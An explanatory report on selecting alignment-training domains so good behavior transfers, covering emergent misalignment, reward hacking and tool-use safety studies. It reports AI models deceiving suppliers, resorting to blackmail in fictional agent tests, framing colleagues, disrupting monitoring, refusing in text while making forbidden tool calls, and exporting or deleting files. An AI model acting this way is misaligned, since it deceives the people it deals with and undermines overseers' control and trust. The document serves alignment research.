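# Choosing training domains so that alignment generalizes to untrained ones

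## What it means to cover a domain, and why not all can be covered

Alignment training is the part of a large language model's training that shapes how the model behaves, including what it helps with, what it refuses, and how honest it is. Developers can cover only a small share of the situations a model will encounter in use. For the rest, they depend on good behavior carrying over from the training data. Choosing training domains means picking the situations to train on so that as much good behavior as possible carries over to the others.

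A small automated store in a San Francisco office shows the problem. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the store for about a month, finding suppliers, setting prices and answering customers. Anthropic had trained the model to be a helpful assistant, not a shopkeeper. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff immediately tried to make it misbehave. The model handled familiar kinds of requests well, turning down orders for sensitive items and refusing to explain how to make harmful substances, but it handled money badly. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned the discounts, the model said it would end them, but it brought them back within days.

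Anthropic guessed that training for helpfulness had made the model too willing to grant requests. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools but still no training in shopkeeping, Anthropic again suspected that the models were making business decisions out of a wish to be nice. Nobody tested that explanation directly, and stricter procedures and better tools stopped many of the losses. The explanation is still plausible, because giving people what they ask for is usually good in a chat but often bad when running a shop with instructions to make a profit.

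Newer models have gone wrong in the same line of work for a different reason. In September 2026, Andon Labs, the evaluation company that helped to run the shop, put three models in charge of a simulated vending business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, for example, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Correcting a model's tendency to price too leniently would not have prevented this deception.

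### How alignment training works

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It picks up knowledge and the habits of all sorts of writers and characters, including fictional AIs. Developers then use four main methods of alignment training to change which of those habits appear.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses or actions, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the developer generates documents or stories, for example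 about an AI that acts well under pressure, and trains the model on them as ordinary text, as in pretraining.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses SDF, SFT and RL together on its Claude models. Each method needs material about particular situations, whether as prompts, pairs, tasks or stories, and someone has to choose those situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot list and train on every scenario in which a model might do wrong.

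### What a domain is

A domain is any group of situations that a developer treats as one unit when choosing training data. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to tell his elderly mother that her scan shows cancer. A developer could use several features of this request to decide which domain it belongs to.

The topic is what the prompt is about, here medicine. If he asks how to tell her that her savings are gone, the topic becomes finance and little else changes. The task is what he wants done with the topic. Here it is advice, but he could instead ask for a summary of the hospital's letter to read to her, and the model would then have to decide whether the summary may leave out the prognosis. The format is the form of the interaction. In a plain chat the model can only reply, but as an agent with access to his email it could write to the hospital or the mother, and a sent message is hard to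 take back. The language can also change, for example from English to Vietnamese. Culture can vary even when the language doesn't. In some families relatives expect to hear a prognosis before the patient does, while other families would consider that a betrayal. Honesty matters in every version, but it requires something slightly different in each.

Researchers divide domains in different ways. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, build their datasets as grids with two axes, the context of a prompt and the function the model performs on it. They call the context a "domain", but "topic" is clearer because domains in the wider sense can be defined by any of the features above. A domain is covered if it appears in the alignment training data and uncovered otherwise. An uncovered domain is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs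 from the training data in kind, as the shop differed from a chat, and not only in which examples the developer sampled.

### Why nobody can cover every combination

Take 30 topics, 10 tasks, 4 formats, 50 languages and 60 values that a response may have to respect, such as honesty, privacy or fairness. The number of combinations is

30 × 10 × 4 × 50 × 60 = 3,600,000.

None of these figures is unreasonably large. A test set by Askin and colleagues spans 29 topics and four tasks, which already makes 116 cells, and its 240 prompts average about two per cell. The product also leaves out culture, and including ten cultures would raise it to 36 million.

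Real datasets are far too small to cover such a grid. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used about 10,000 transcripts containing 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 tokens each. Even if every transcript fell in a different combination, the dataset would cover less than 0.3% of them. One transcript for each combination would take nearly 11 billion tokens, and a model seldom learns much from one transcript. Askin and colleagues generated 4,100 training prompts for every cell of a twelve-cell grid, and the same density here would require almost 15 billion examples.

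A rich developer could have a model generate 11 billion tokens, but checking the transcripts would be harder. Reading all 3.6 million once, at five minutes each, would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. The grid also leaves out anything missing from the list used to build it, so a developer who had never thought of an AI shopkeeper would have no shop in any of the 3.6 million cells.

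The same arithmetic gives some hope, because sixty well-chosen examples are enough for every topic, task, format, language and value to appear at least once. Pairing every language with every value takes at least 3,000. A training set near the small end would be enough if honesty learned in English medical chats carried over to financial agent tasks in Vietnamese without training on them, but even millions of examples would leave gaps if nothing carried over.

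### What can happen in an uncovered domain

Transfer is the change in behavior in one domain caused by training in another. It can help or harm, and an uncovered domain has three possible outcomes.

Good behavior may carry over from trained domains to untrained ones. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. They then tested it as an agent that faced its own dilemma and had tools to act on its choice. Misbehavior fell from 22% to about 1%, although the training chats contained no agents and totaled only 3 million tokens.

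The model may instead fall back on habits from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues use this to explain why Claude 4, whose alignment data was nearly all chat, sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as an agent in fictional tests. In their account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation well. The name may have helped evoke the trained character. Better alignment data and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem too, but this is weaker evidence about the cause, because both could help even if the misbehavior had a different cause.

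A learned behavior may also carry over to a setting where it is wrong, as the shopkeeper's generosity seems to have done. From outside, this can look like a fallback, since both produce a bad action in an unfamiliar setting. More examples of good conduct should help with a fallback, because training left a gap there. But if a learned behavior has spread too far, more examples of that behavior could make things worse, and the model needs cases that show where the behavior should not apply.

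### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from an experiment Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The users never asked for insecure code, and the answers never warned about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, in which training on bad behavior in one narrow domain leads to broad bad behavior, is called emergent misalignment.

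Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the well-known misalignment rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Training on secure code, as a control, did not produce the effect. On the original tests, neither did a second control, which trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, stresses that the answers in the teaching version were identical to the harmful ones, so the code alone cannot explain what spread, and the request around it changed what the model learned. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version does misbehave when a test prompt echoes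 the educational framing.

Other groups have reproduced the main effect, though not consistently in every model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training on insecure code and on bad advice about eight other topics, including health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with RL, which gave the model only a score and no bad examples to copy. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, saw alignment fall after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it on both training runs in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. That apparent size threshold may partly reflect their test, since Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*,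 used different prompts and measured misalignment after insecure-code training in models of about 30 billion parameters.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model, which bears on whether misalignment is a fallback or a learned behavior that spreads. Giordani argues that fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment and the pretrained habits return. As evidence, Giordani shows that the misaligned model and its pretrained ancestor assign similar probabilities to the same harmful text, while the aligned version suppresses it. Wang and colleagues found internal features that correspond to malicious characters, and adjusting these features raises or lowers misalignment. Related work uses persona vectors, each the average difference in a model's internal activations between responses that show a trait and responses that oppose it. Wang and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o without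 safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. This fits poorly with erosion alone, because that version had much less safety training to lose.

Under either account, a model need not misbehave equally on all prompts. Li and colleagues found that misbehavior weakens as prompts move further from the training data in the model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Misbehavior can also be hard to detect. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When asked to format its answers as Python strings, which resemble the coding data, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

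The experiment shows that a few thousand examples in one narrow domain can change behavior in many others, but not that good behavior spreads as easily as bad. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But Dubiński and colleagues trained insecure-code models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat and still found misalignment when prompts contained code-related cues. The second test deserves more weight because it was more demanding, and in it the repair stayed near the domains that the repair data covered.

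### Representing a population and covering a space

A developer who cannot train on everything will want a good sample, and "good" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse.

A representative sample matches the proportions of some stated population of people, prompts or cultures. If 40% of requests concern software, 40% of the examples do too. This is the right design for estimating an average, such as how often users are satisfied.

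Covering a space means leaving no candidate situation far from every selected one. The usual measure is the covering radius, the distance from the worst-served candidate to its nearest selected item. For a selected set S, candidates x and a distance d,

radius(S) = max over x of ( min over s in S of d(x, s) ).

The formula does not include how common a situation is. Suppose there are ten domains, equally far apart, and one accounts for 91% of use while the other nine account for 1% each. Allocating ten examples in proportion to use would put nine in the common domain and one in a rare domain, leaving eight domains with none, whereas choosing them for coverage would put one in each. Random sampling from real traffic has the same weakness on a larger scale. A situation that makes up one request in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 sampled prompts, and running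 a shop was surely rarer than that in 2025.

Covering also has drawbacks. It uses examples on unusual cases, a single outlier can determine the radius, and the result depends on how distance is measured. If two prompts are close by that measure but training on one doesn't help with the other, a small radius is misleading. A coreset, which is a small subset of data chosen so that training on it approximates training on the full dataset, can serve either aim. Its quality depends on what the full dataset contains, so a coreset of last month's chats will have all the gaps that those chats have.

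Proportions still matter when deciding whose judgment a model should follow, because people disagree about values and a survey can show how many hold each view. But a survey only about chatbots gives the developer no examples of an agent handling someone else's money, even if its respondents perfectly represent humanity.

### The decisions in order

A practitioner meets the choices roughly in this order, though a bad result late on often sends the work back to the start.

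1. Decide what counts as a separate domain. If a change of topic hardly affects behavior while a change of task or format does, a long list of topics wastes effort.
2. Measure transfer between candidate domains, or predict it where measurement costs too much.
3. Group the candidates that behave alike and pick a subset to train on.
4. Settle how many domains the budget allows, and whether the examples should show only the right action or also the reasons for it.
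5. Set the order of the data, the weight of each domain and the point at which training stops.
6. Choose languages and cultures, which need separate treatment because a translated prompt can keep the assumptions of the place it came from.
7. Decide where a representative sample of people should guide the values in the examples, and where it should not.
8. Test the model on domains kept out of training from the beginning. The developer has to set these aside before step 3, since a domain that has shaped the selection can no longer give an independent result.

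## Deciding what counts as a separate domain: topic, task or format

A method for choosing training data works from a list of domains, so it can account only for differences that the list records. Suppose a developer lists thirty topics and includes each one in the data. If every example is a plain chat, the data will cover every topic but contain no examples of how to behave with tools. The developer therefore first has to decide which differences between situations should separate domains. A difference matters if good behavior learned on one side of it doesn't generalize to the other.

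Researchers have tested topic, task and format in this way, but mostly by training a model to behave badly and seeing where else the bad behavior appears. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how good behavior spreads.

### Topic and task

Askin and colleagues make the most direct comparison of topic and task, using a grid that crosses three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks. In the advice cells, a user describes a situation and asks what to do. In the tutoring cells, the user wants to understand how something works. The critique cells contain a draft or forum post to evaluate, and the summarization cells a short passage to condense. Every prompt has a good answer and a bad one, and the task determines what a bad answer looks like. When a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks about stopping, the bad advice is simply to stop taking the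 pills. When a user wants a summary of a passage that warns about holding too much of an employer's stock, the bad summary leaves out the warning.

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the bad answers from one cell at a time, then tested each model on new prompts from all twelve cells. Another AI model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish did not count.

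The training task made a large difference. Averaged over the twelve test cells, OLMo-3-7B gave misaligned answers 62.7% of the time after training on tutoring, 52.3% after advice, 46.7% after critique and 24.2% after summarization. The training topic made almost no difference, with averages of 47.9% for finance, 46.1% for medicine and 45.5% for sports.

These averages show how much misalignment each kind of data causes overall, but not which tasks or topics it spreads to. Askin and colleagues report that the misalignment rate was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, and that it varied much less from topic to topic. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do.

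Rates for individual cells come from a related distillation experiment, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probability for each token. The teachers had learned bad behavior in one cell, and the students picked up the misalignment even though they learned from the teachers on a broad set of ordinary prompts. This table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from students based on Qwen3-14B.

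| Teacher's training cell | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
| Medical advice | 44.2 | 87.5 | 28.0 | 4.5 |
| Finance tutoring | 53.0 | 56.8 | 61.3 | 42.0 |
| Sports summarization | 8.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 24.5 |

The table only partly supports the rule that task matters more than topic. With a medical advice teacher, changing just the task to tutoring halves the rate, as the rule predicts. With a medical tutoring teacher, however, changing the task to advice raises the rate, while changing the topic to finance lowers it by 20 points.

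Part of the reason is that some prompts leave more room for a bad answer than others. Even the student of a summarization teacher gave misaligned summaries only 24.5% of the time. Askin and colleagues call this room a prompt's "EM surface", and prompts that an AI model rated as having more of it produced more misalignment.

Dividing each rate by the rate that a teacher trained in the test cell itself produces gives a fairer comparison. Moving between medical and finance tutoring then preserves 74% or 81% of the effect, depending on the direction, and moving between medical advice and medical tutoring preserves 68% or 85%. For this pair of tasks, changing the task reduces the effect about as much as changing the topic. The sports summarization teacher, by contrast, produced only 13% of the possible effect on medical tutoring, but the medical tutoring teacher affected sports summaries slightly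 more than the summarization teacher did. A few cells from one model aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a developer should test particular pairs of tasks, in both directions, before treating every task as a separate domain.

### A synthetic control

Real topics and tasks overlap in ways that are hard to measure, so Askin and colleagues also built an artificial version in which they controlled the overlap. A topic is a set of 16 symbols with rules for which can follow which, and a prompt is a random walk through three to six of them. A task is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk. Each task has two valid answers, such as the last symbol or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one of them misaligned. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on both kinds of answer, then aligned it by training it on the aligned answers in every cell. Finally, they trained it on the misaligned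 answers in a single cell for only ten steps.

In one run, the misaligned answer for the trained task was the first repeated symbol in the walk instead of the first unique one. The rate of misaligned answers on this task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five topics, including one with almost nothing in common with the training topic. The rate rose by 59 to 78 points on a task about the most and least frequent symbols, and hardly at all on a task about majorities. In a larger version with graded similarities, transfer increased with both topic similarity and task similarity, but task similarity had the stronger effect.

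This is good evidence that behavior can transfer easily between topics, even when they share little. It is weaker evidence that differences between tasks block transfer, because each artificial task has its own definition of a wrong answer. The setup includes nothing like a general willingness to do harm, which a language model could carry from giving advice to writing summaries.

The control also suggests when topics might need finer division. Misalignment spread further across topics on tasks the aligned model had performed accurately than on tasks it had learned poorly. If good behavior follows the same pattern, a developer needs more topics for tasks the model does poorly. But this result comes from six artificial tasks.

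### Why repair is easier than spread

Askin and colleagues then retrained the misaligned models on good answers, again from one cell at a time. Good answers from almost any cell brought misalignment on their 29-topic test set close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Distillation from an aligned teacher cut the average misalignment rate in misaligned Llama-3.1-8B models from 75.3% to 0.4%. Distillation from a misaligned teacher was less effective, since the students never became quite as misaligned as the teacher.

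Good behavior may not always spread this easily, so a developer can't assume that training on any one cell will be enough. These models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, and Askin and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the asymmetry. The good answers may have restored old behavior instead of teaching anything new. A developer preparing a model for its first work as an agent can't count on having old behavior to restore. The test prompts were also all plain chat, and Dubiński and colleagues found that similar repairs can fail when a prompt contains cues from the original bad data.

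In distillation experiments, Askin and colleagues kept a medical tutoring teacher but took the training answers from a model misaligned on sports summaries. The student's average misalignment barely changed, from 52.8% to 51.7%. When they kept those sports answers and switched to a sports summarization teacher, it fell to 16.4%. The prompts affected how much misalignment the student picked up, with math problems transferring much less than general questions, but the teacher largely determined where it appeared. Developers who train on another model's outputs therefore need to test the teacher in each domain, as well as divide the prompts into domains.

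### Format

Every example in the grid is a single message and a reply. Li and colleagues kept the content and changed the format. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, turning a question about exercise, supplements and blood donation into a function with a field for each fact. They also rewrote insecure code as a chat in which a programmer asks for advice. Models trained on the code versions gave an average of 52.5% fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

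The researchers also looked in each model for a "misalignment direction", similar to a persona vector, that raises misalignment when added and lowers it when removed. In a Qwen model, the direction from bad medical advice closely matched the one from a chat dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones). The similarity between the medical chats and the same medical content written as code was only 0.46. Changing the format therefore altered the effect of training more than replacing the subject with an unrelated one.

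Evidence on good behavior comes from Claude 4's blackmail, which Kutasov and colleagues attributed largely to the lack of tool use in its alignment data. They also considered whether the alignment training had accidentally rewarded bad behavior, or whether training for other abilities had encouraged it. But misalignment kept falling during further RL, which is hard to explain if the alignment training was rewarding it. That run used only harmlessness tasks, though, so it is weak evidence against the idea that training for other abilities was to blame.

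They then tested whether a more varied format would help. Their original RL tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) with a short system prompt or none. They kept the user's messages unchanged but added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present. Mixing in these tasks still made the model improve faster on tests of whether an agent will resort to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

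The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's summary reports a substantial reduction in misalignment, while its results section reports a small but significant improvement. The experiment also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Even so, an easy change of format improved behavior that a wide range of topics had not fixed.

Bad training can produce similarly uneven results in tests of agents. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Their models learned to cheat in most settings, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One version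 of OLMo-3-7B misbehaved 65% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but only 4% of the time in a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. It gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the standard questions that Betley and colleagues had used. These tests differ in more than format, so they don't isolate its effect, but a developer who had used only the standard questions would have missed most of the problem.

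### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can also behave differently in its text and its tool calls within a single interaction. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six commercial and open models simulated tools in six regulated industries, then asked for data that the models should not access. The prompts included plain requests and jailbreaks. In 17,420 interactions, the researchers recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and whether its final message refused the request. They counted a "gap" when the model attempted a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and revealed no personal data.

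With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times but also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 7% of its text refusals. Explicit safety instructions made these gaps between text and action less common in most of the models, but 219 remained across all six.

Gaps were less common as a share of all interactions. Under a neutral system prompt, they made up 21% of interactions for GPT-5.2 and 2% to 8% for the other models. It was more common for a model to make the forbidden call and then reveal personal data. Some gaps may also be less serious than they sound, because the researchers scored only the final message. A model that looked up a record and then declined to share it because of what it contained would count as having a gap.

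Under the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its interactions. Among interactions with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call was between 11% and 24% for every model. A developer who compared only the overall rates could mistake reluctance to use tools for good judgment about when to use them.

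Changing the wording of the system prompt moved the share of interactions without a forbidden call by 57 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 21 for Claude. This is a reason to vary system prompts as part of the format, as Kutasov and colleagues did, rather than attach the same one to every example.

Cartagena and Teixeira ran no version without tools, so their study can't show how models would have handled the same requests in plain chat. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) made that comparison in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting payments to avoid the limit. In their example, a model asked to move $2,000 refused as a chatbot but sent $1,000 twice when it had a transfer tool. Llama 3.1 never recommended a violation in text, but with tools it attempted or made forbidden transfers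 in 63% of ordinary cases and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral 7B with tools did so in none of the ordinary cases but in 76% of the ambiguous ones.

This test covered only two older models on one task, and a chatbot without tools could not have made a forbidden transfer. Still, the results show that a model's correct statement of a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule when it can act. Together with Anthropic's results, they are a strong reason to treat chat and tool use as separate domains until a test shows otherwise.

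### Why agent tasks may need finer division

Once a model acts as an agent, a broad label such as "customer service" may hide important differences between tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) that safe ways of doing a task are harder to generalize than the ability to do it. For example, if a drone's destination moves slightly, the shortest route usually changes slightly. But if a restricted area lies in between, the same small move can shift the safe route to the other side of that area.

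They make this precise with the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply an output can change when the input changes. For a function f that turns a task V into a way of controlling the system,

Lip(f) = the largest possible value of ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖

over all pairs of different tasks. (Strictly, it is the least upper bound.) A high value generally makes a function harder to learn from a few examples, because nearby tasks can need very different actions. Slutzky and colleagues studied a simple system in which the next state depends linearly on the current state, the agent's action and outside disturbances. A safe controller has to perform well under the worst disturbances, while an ordinary one only has to do well on average. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, the constant for the safe controller can be arbitrarily larger than the constant for the ordinary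 one.

They also trained a simulated drone and a LLaMA-3.2 model working with customer records, using demonstrations from either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The proof covers a much simpler system than a language model, so the customer-records experiment is the more relevant evidence. It means that a developer should merge two agent tasks only if a model trained on one can do the other and does it safely.

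### Could one mechanism make fine divisions unnecessary?

If all harmful behavior depended on the same small part of a model, alignment training in one domain might fix it everywhere. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found some support for this view. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much each weight helped to produce them. For a weight W and a loss L on those answers, the estimate is

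increase in loss if W is set to zero ≈ −W × ∂L/∂W.

The researchers then set the weights that contributed most to harmful answers to zero, sparing any that were important for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks and preserved most other abilities. Removing weights chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The harmful behavior was easier to separate from useful abilities in aligned models than in pretrained ones, which suggests that alignment training helped concentrate it.

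This is a strong argument against treating malware, hate speech and physical harm as separate domains when the model's job is to refuse requests in chat. It doesn't show that tasks or formats can be merged, because in these tests the task was always to answer a harmful request and the format was always text. The finding agrees with Askin and colleagues, who also saw behavior generalize easily across topics.

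Other results from the same study count against a single mechanism for all misbehavior. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights for harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment, and that a second set of weights contributes to it. This second set was mostly the same for bad advice about medicine, sports and finance. Those datasets also share a format, the request for advice, and Li and colleagues found that the similarity does not hold outside that format. In an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the misalignment direction found with insecure code made the model more misaligned.

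Misalignment rates can also differ by topic when the task stays the same. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave twelve models the same job, summarizing and logging confidential company documents, in 16 industries. Half of the documents contained evidence of wrongdoing. A run counted as misaligned if the model exported, deleted or altered files, or emailed outsiders such as regulators or journalists. Averaged across models, the misalignment rate ranged from 24.4% for labor rights documents to 42.5% for environmental ones.

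Some people would want an agent to report serious wrongdoing, so a higher rate isn't always worse. The gap of 18 percentage points still matters to a developer who wants consistent conduct. But it may come from the documents rather than the industries. Each industry had only eight documents, all written by an AI model, and one set may have described more alarming events than another. The choice of model mattered far more, with rates of 0.3% for GPT-5-mini and 43.4% for Gemma-3-12B.

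Cartagena and Teixeira found an even wider gap between industries. Under the neutral prompt, models avoided forbidden tool calls in 56% of interactions about human resources but only 20% of those about education. Each industry had its own tools and rules, so this comparison mixes the effect of topic with that of format details. Together, all these results most likely mean that topic matters little in ordinary chat but may matter more when a model acts, because a new industry brings new tools, rules and ways to do damage.

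### Running a pilot

A developer can settle these questions with a small pilot rather than relying on other people's models. The pilot can show where behavior stops spreading, as long as it changes one thing at a time. Suppose the goal is a model that mentions serious risks even when the user hasn't asked about them. The starting domain could be medical advice in plain chat, with four variations.

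| What changes | Test domain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Advice about a medicine, in plain chat |
| Topic | Advice about a loan, in plain chat |
| Task | A summary of a leaflet about the medicine, in plain chat |
| System prompt | Advice about the medicine, with long instructions from a pharmacy |
| Tools | The same request, but the model can place an order |

The developer trains one copy of the model on the starting domain and tests it on all five. Training another copy on each of the other domains shows how much improvement was possible there. The share of the improvement that transfers is then

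transfer share = improvement from training on the starting domain / improvement from training on the test domain.

If risk warnings in summaries rise by 10 percentage points after training on advice and by 40 after training on summaries, then training on advice produced 25% of the possible improvement. Without dividing by the possible improvement, a test domain in which the model already behaved well would look like a failure of transfer. The percentage means little when the possible improvement is close to zero, so such a domain needs harder test prompts.

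The pilot should teach good behavior that the model lacks, because a model that someone has deliberately misaligned may recover too easily, as it did for Askin and colleagues. The pilot should also measure transfer in both directions, since training on tutoring affected summaries far more than training on summaries affected tutoring. With small models, the pilot would be quick to run. Askin and colleagues reported fine-tuning runs of 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU, so five domains with three repetitions would take at most 19 hours, plus the time to write and check the examples.

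The developer should split domains first by topic, task or format, whichever lowers the transfer share most when it changes, provided that the drop is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Where nearly everything transfers, one domain is enough, and the developer can still vary its examples in that respect with little extra work. Before dropping topic from the list, the developer should repeat the topic comparison with the model acting as an agent, because changing one thing at a time can't reveal whether a new topic that is harmless in chat causes trouble when the model has tools.

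## Measuring and predicting how training in one domain changes another

A pilot with one starting domain shows only how far behavior spreads from that domain. To choose among dozens of candidates, a developer needs this information for every pair of domains and can collect it in a transfer matrix. The developer trains a fresh copy of the model on each domain, tests each copy on all the domains, and records its changes in behavior as one row. Each row shows how training on one domain affects the others, and each column shows which kinds of training help or harm one domain. The diagonal entries, where the training and test domains are the same, show whether the training worked at all.

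Askin and colleagues compared tasks and topics in a grid, which is a matrix of this kind for bad behavior. A much larger matrix covers good behavior and has values as its rows and columns.

### Training on 49 values and testing on 66

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. They kept values that a judge could recognize in a single exchange and that had a clear opposite. Examples include giving honest feedback on creative work when the author is hoping for praise, and pointing out extra bugs in a user's code but not fixing them unless asked.

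They trained a separate copy of each of four open models, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, for each value. For DPO, they searched existing preference datasets for pairs in which one response followed the value much better than the other, and found enough for 4,000 pairs on each of 49 values. For SFT, another model wrote 5,000 examples per value. Four models and two methods gave eight matrices, which they compared on the same 49 rows and 66 columns.

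Every test scenario set two values against each other, so that the model could fully act on only one of them. The 11,188 scenarios provided about 340 tests of each value. An AI judge scored how well the model's action fitted the value, and averaging these scores gives a number between 0 and 1. If training changes the average from a to a′, the matrix entry is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) for a gain, and (a′ − a) / a for a loss.

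A gain is therefore a share of the room for improvement, and a loss is a share of the starting score. If training on honest feedback raises the score for another value from 0.60 to 0.80, the entry is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. If the score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the entry is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25. An older version of the measure divided losses by the room for improvement too, which exaggerated small losses when a model started near 1. A fall from 0.98 to 0.80 would have scored −9 instead of −0.18.

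The diagonal entries averaged between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the model and method. For Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, they averaged 0.33, while the off-diagonal entries averaged 0.18 in absolute value. Training on one value therefore moved the others about half as far as it moved the intended one. Some of the movement in the other values comes from the test itself, since a model that favors one value in a conflict has to neglect the other. A developer can convert an entry to the transfer share used in the pilot by dividing it by the diagonal entry in the same column, as long as both are gains.

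### Including columns for side effects

The columns should also include traits that nobody is trying to teach. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train eight open models on 15 values, one at a time. Whatever the value, the models became more validating and used more empathetic language. Training on creativity made them comply with harmful requests more often than training on deception or violence did. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes. The models were also instructed in a system prompt to express the value, so training alone might have weaker effects.

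Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found similar surprises in a matrix of 24 traits. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of cooperation made all three models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model to say it is sentient often made it more power-seeking. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so any single entry could be due to chance, but an effect that appears in all three models is less likely to be.

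### Predicting the matrix before training

If a developer could predict the entries from the untrained model, they could skip most of the training runs. Liu and colleagues tested five ways to make these predictions, including one based on persona vectors.

1. Write system prompts that tell the model to follow a value, and others that tell it to do the opposite.
2. Have the base model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt, and discard incoherent answers and those that ignore the instruction.
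3. Use the model's activations on the two sets of answers to calculate a persona vector for each layer.
4. Add each layer's vector to the model's activations while it answers new questions, and keep the layer where this changes its behavior most.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of values.
6. Compare the ranking of pairs by similarity with their ranking in the measured matrix.

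The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

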